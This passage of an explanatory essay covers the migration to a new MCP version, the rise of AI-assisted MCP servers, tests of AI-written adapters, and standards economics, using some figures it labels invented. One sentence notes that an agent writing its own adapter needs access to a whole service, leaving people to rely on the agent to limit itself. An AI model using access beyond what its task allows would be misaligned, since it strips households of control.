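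Shared software does part of this work. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that the four main software libraries for MCP support the new version, so their maintainers have written much of the connecting code once for everyone. Carey (2026) writes in *The next generation of MCP* that a server built with Cloudflare's software can accept requests in both the new format and a recent older one, so most agent products can reconnect without changing their settings. For servers that need sessions, Carey recommends running the old and new versions side by side until existing sessions end. In *Safely Rolling Out the July 28 MCP Update with agentgateway*, Sun (2026) gradually upgraded two servers behind a gateway while agents kept using the same address.

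Some server authors will also face a new running cost. A feature called sampling lets an MCP server use the agent product's model to write or summarise something. The new version marks sampling as outdated, and *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) advises authors to call a model provider directly instead. Authors who relied on the user's model would then need an account with a provider and would presumably pay for its use. The maintainers cannot remove sampling before 28 July 2027.

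Neither Carey nor Jaiswal gives the effort in hours, so the numbers in this example are invented. If 900 simple servers need two hours each and 100 complicated ones need 40, server authors would spend 5,800 hours on the revision, more than two thirds of them on the complicated servers. An AI that rewrites the simple servers in minutes would save less than a third of the total.

These accounts come mostly from people with a reason to present the change favourably. Cloudflare, for instance, sells hosting for MCP servers. Carey quotes Sentry as saying that its early switch did not break its live service. Accounts from operators who had more trouble with the change would be useful.

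### How much AI is in the new adapters

AI now leaves traces in most new MCP servers. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026. To identify them, Stein looked for any one of four traces on GitHub within 30 days of a project's creation:

- a note on a change that names an AI tool as co-author, which coding agents add automatically
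- a settings file for an AI coding tool
- a change submitted from a known AI account
- a mention of an AI tool in the description of a change

This method misses people who copy code from a chat window, since that leaves no trace. As a check, Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the introductory pages of 197 projects. The detector flagged 85, and the method had found traces in only 24 of those. The comparison is rough, because a person can write code by hand and have a model write the introduction.

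The method can also overcount. Mentions of AI tools were the most common trace in the check, and Stein considers them the most likely to mislead. This is a particular problem for MCP servers, because their authors have an obvious reason to mention Claude or Copilot when listing compatible products. Part of the rise may also come from developers moving from chat windows to coding agents that sign their work. The increase from 6% to 62% is probably too large for these errors to explain entirely, but the exact share is uncertain.

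Servers with early signs of AI assistance had about 11.7 tools each, compared with 8.1 for the rest. AI assistance may encourage authors to add tools, or newer servers may be larger. Either way, a longer list takes more time to review.

Stein's figures don't show how much time AI saved or whether the servers were any good. *From Specification to Service* (Chauhan, Rasheed and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of quality, in which GPT-4o wrote a server for each of seven short API descriptions. The code included every operation in the descriptions. Five servers ran at the first attempt, and the model repaired the other two when given the faulty code. None of the seven had all the folders that the instructions required.

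This is similar to writing an adapter but easier in one respect, because the model could invent the service's behaviour instead of matching an existing one. The researchers chose only descriptions of at most 300 lines, and GPT-4o is now an old model. They checked that the servers started and contained the right operations, which is weak evidence that the servers were secure or free of silent faults, such as an adapter that locks the back door when asked to lock the front one.

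There is even less evidence on upkeep. A practitioner writing for the Agentic AI Foundation says the most common problem in long-running collections of MCP servers is tools with no recorded owner and no planned end date. AI could make this worse by letting people create more tools than anyone maintains, or better by helping the next person understand abandoned code. A useful study would follow AI-written and hand-written adapters to the same services for a year and record how long each took to repair after a change.

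### Who pays first

Even when a standard saves work overall, the companies that create it may end up doing more work than if they had built separate tool sets. In the original invented figures, with 20 adopters and code written by hand, suppose the first five companies do all 400 hours of work on the standard. Each spends 90 hours, including its adapter, compared with 40 for a separate tool set. The other fifteen spend ten hours each. The group saves 200 hours, but each founder spends 50 hours more than it would have alone and would have been better off joining later.

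Membership fees spread the cost over later adopters, but the Alliance's prices also affect who shapes the standard. A company that certifies 14 products a year pays the same total whether it joins as an Adopter or as a voting Participant, because a Participant's lower fee per product offsets its higher membership fee. A maker of one lamp pays $13,000 more in its first year to have a vote. Households benefit if locking and unlocking stay separate commands, but they have no seat of their own in the working groups that decide this.

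Whether companies adopt a shared standard depends as much on what they expect other companies to do as on fees. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, 1985) shows that if every company prefers a new standard and knows that the others do too, they all switch. If each is unsure what the others prefer, they may all stay with the old standard even though they would all be better off switching, a problem the paper calls excess inertia.

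*Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) adds the effect of existing users. The first people to leave an established standard bear most of the burden, because they can't work with the majority until others follow. But newcomers may also adopt a new standard too quickly, stranding the people who still depend on the old one.

MCP's maintainers reduced both risks with the version they released in July 2026. They had published a release candidate in May so companies could see the changes early, and some vendors had working software when the final version appeared, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Early adopters can keep their existing users by running servers that accept both the old and new versions. The maintainers also give a year's notice before removing features, which protects companies that move late.

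AI-written adapters should weaken this kind of lock-in, because a company can leave an old standard and still translate for partners that use it. But *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (Farrell and Saloner, 1992) shows that when people can buy a converter between rival technologies, fewer join a common standard, and the group can end up worse off if the converter works imperfectly. A near-perfect adapter would avoid most of that loss.

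### Is agreement still worth the trouble?

People who think easily written adapters make common vocabularies unnecessary can point to how slowly standards develop. Matter did not support cameras until three years after its launch, whereas a model can read a camera maker's documentation today and write an adapter that includes features no rival offers. The model can also rewrite the adapter when the maker changes its service. Stein raises the possibility that agents will build tools as they need them, in which case nobody would have to maintain an adapter after the task was done.

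Tools can still be narrow when AI writes the adapters. A household could define `lock_door` once and have a model write the code behind it for every brand it buys. Its rule would stay the same when it replaced a lock, even if the makers hadn't agreed on a standard. A company could do the same with its own list of permitted payments or calendar changes. Companies with unusual equipment may have no better option, since no standards body is likely to define actions for a machine that only a few factories own.

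The household still has to check that each adapter does what `lock_door` is supposed to do. One maker's "secure" command might turn the bolt, while another's only switches on an alarm. Whoever checks this needs to understand the lock as well as the code. If an agent writes its own adapter during a task, it needs access to the maker's whole service before any narrow tool exists, so the household has to rely on the agent to limit itself.

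People who think agreed meanings are scarcer than code see this checking as the main part of the work. In the invented example, review takes 43% of the hours for a separate tool set when people write the code by hand, and 79% when AI writes it. AI-written code can also be tested against a standard. Because Matter defines what `LockDoor` must do, a manufacturer can have a model write an adapter, run the certification tests and send any failures back to the model until the adapter passes. A shared vocabulary therefore makes AI-written adapters more useful, even though it is also an alternative to them.

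The disagreement depends largely on whether AI speeds up review as well as writing. If every review in the example took a tenth of the time, the threshold would rise from 21 adopters to 69, and many small groups would do better with separate tool sets. Models can help reviewers read code, but they are less able to help them work out what a maker meant by vague documentation. A model that makes a mistake about a lock when writing its adapter may also repeat the mistake when reviewing it.

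Agreeing on shared definitions is probably still worth the effort for locks and payments, where many companies offer the same few actions and a mistake is serious. For a company's own database or a rare machine, an AI-written adapter behind a locally defined tool is likely to be the better choice. A platform could test the harder cases in between by having a model write adapters for twenty devices from their manuals, giving it shared definitions for ten of them, and timing how long reviewers take to approve each adapter.
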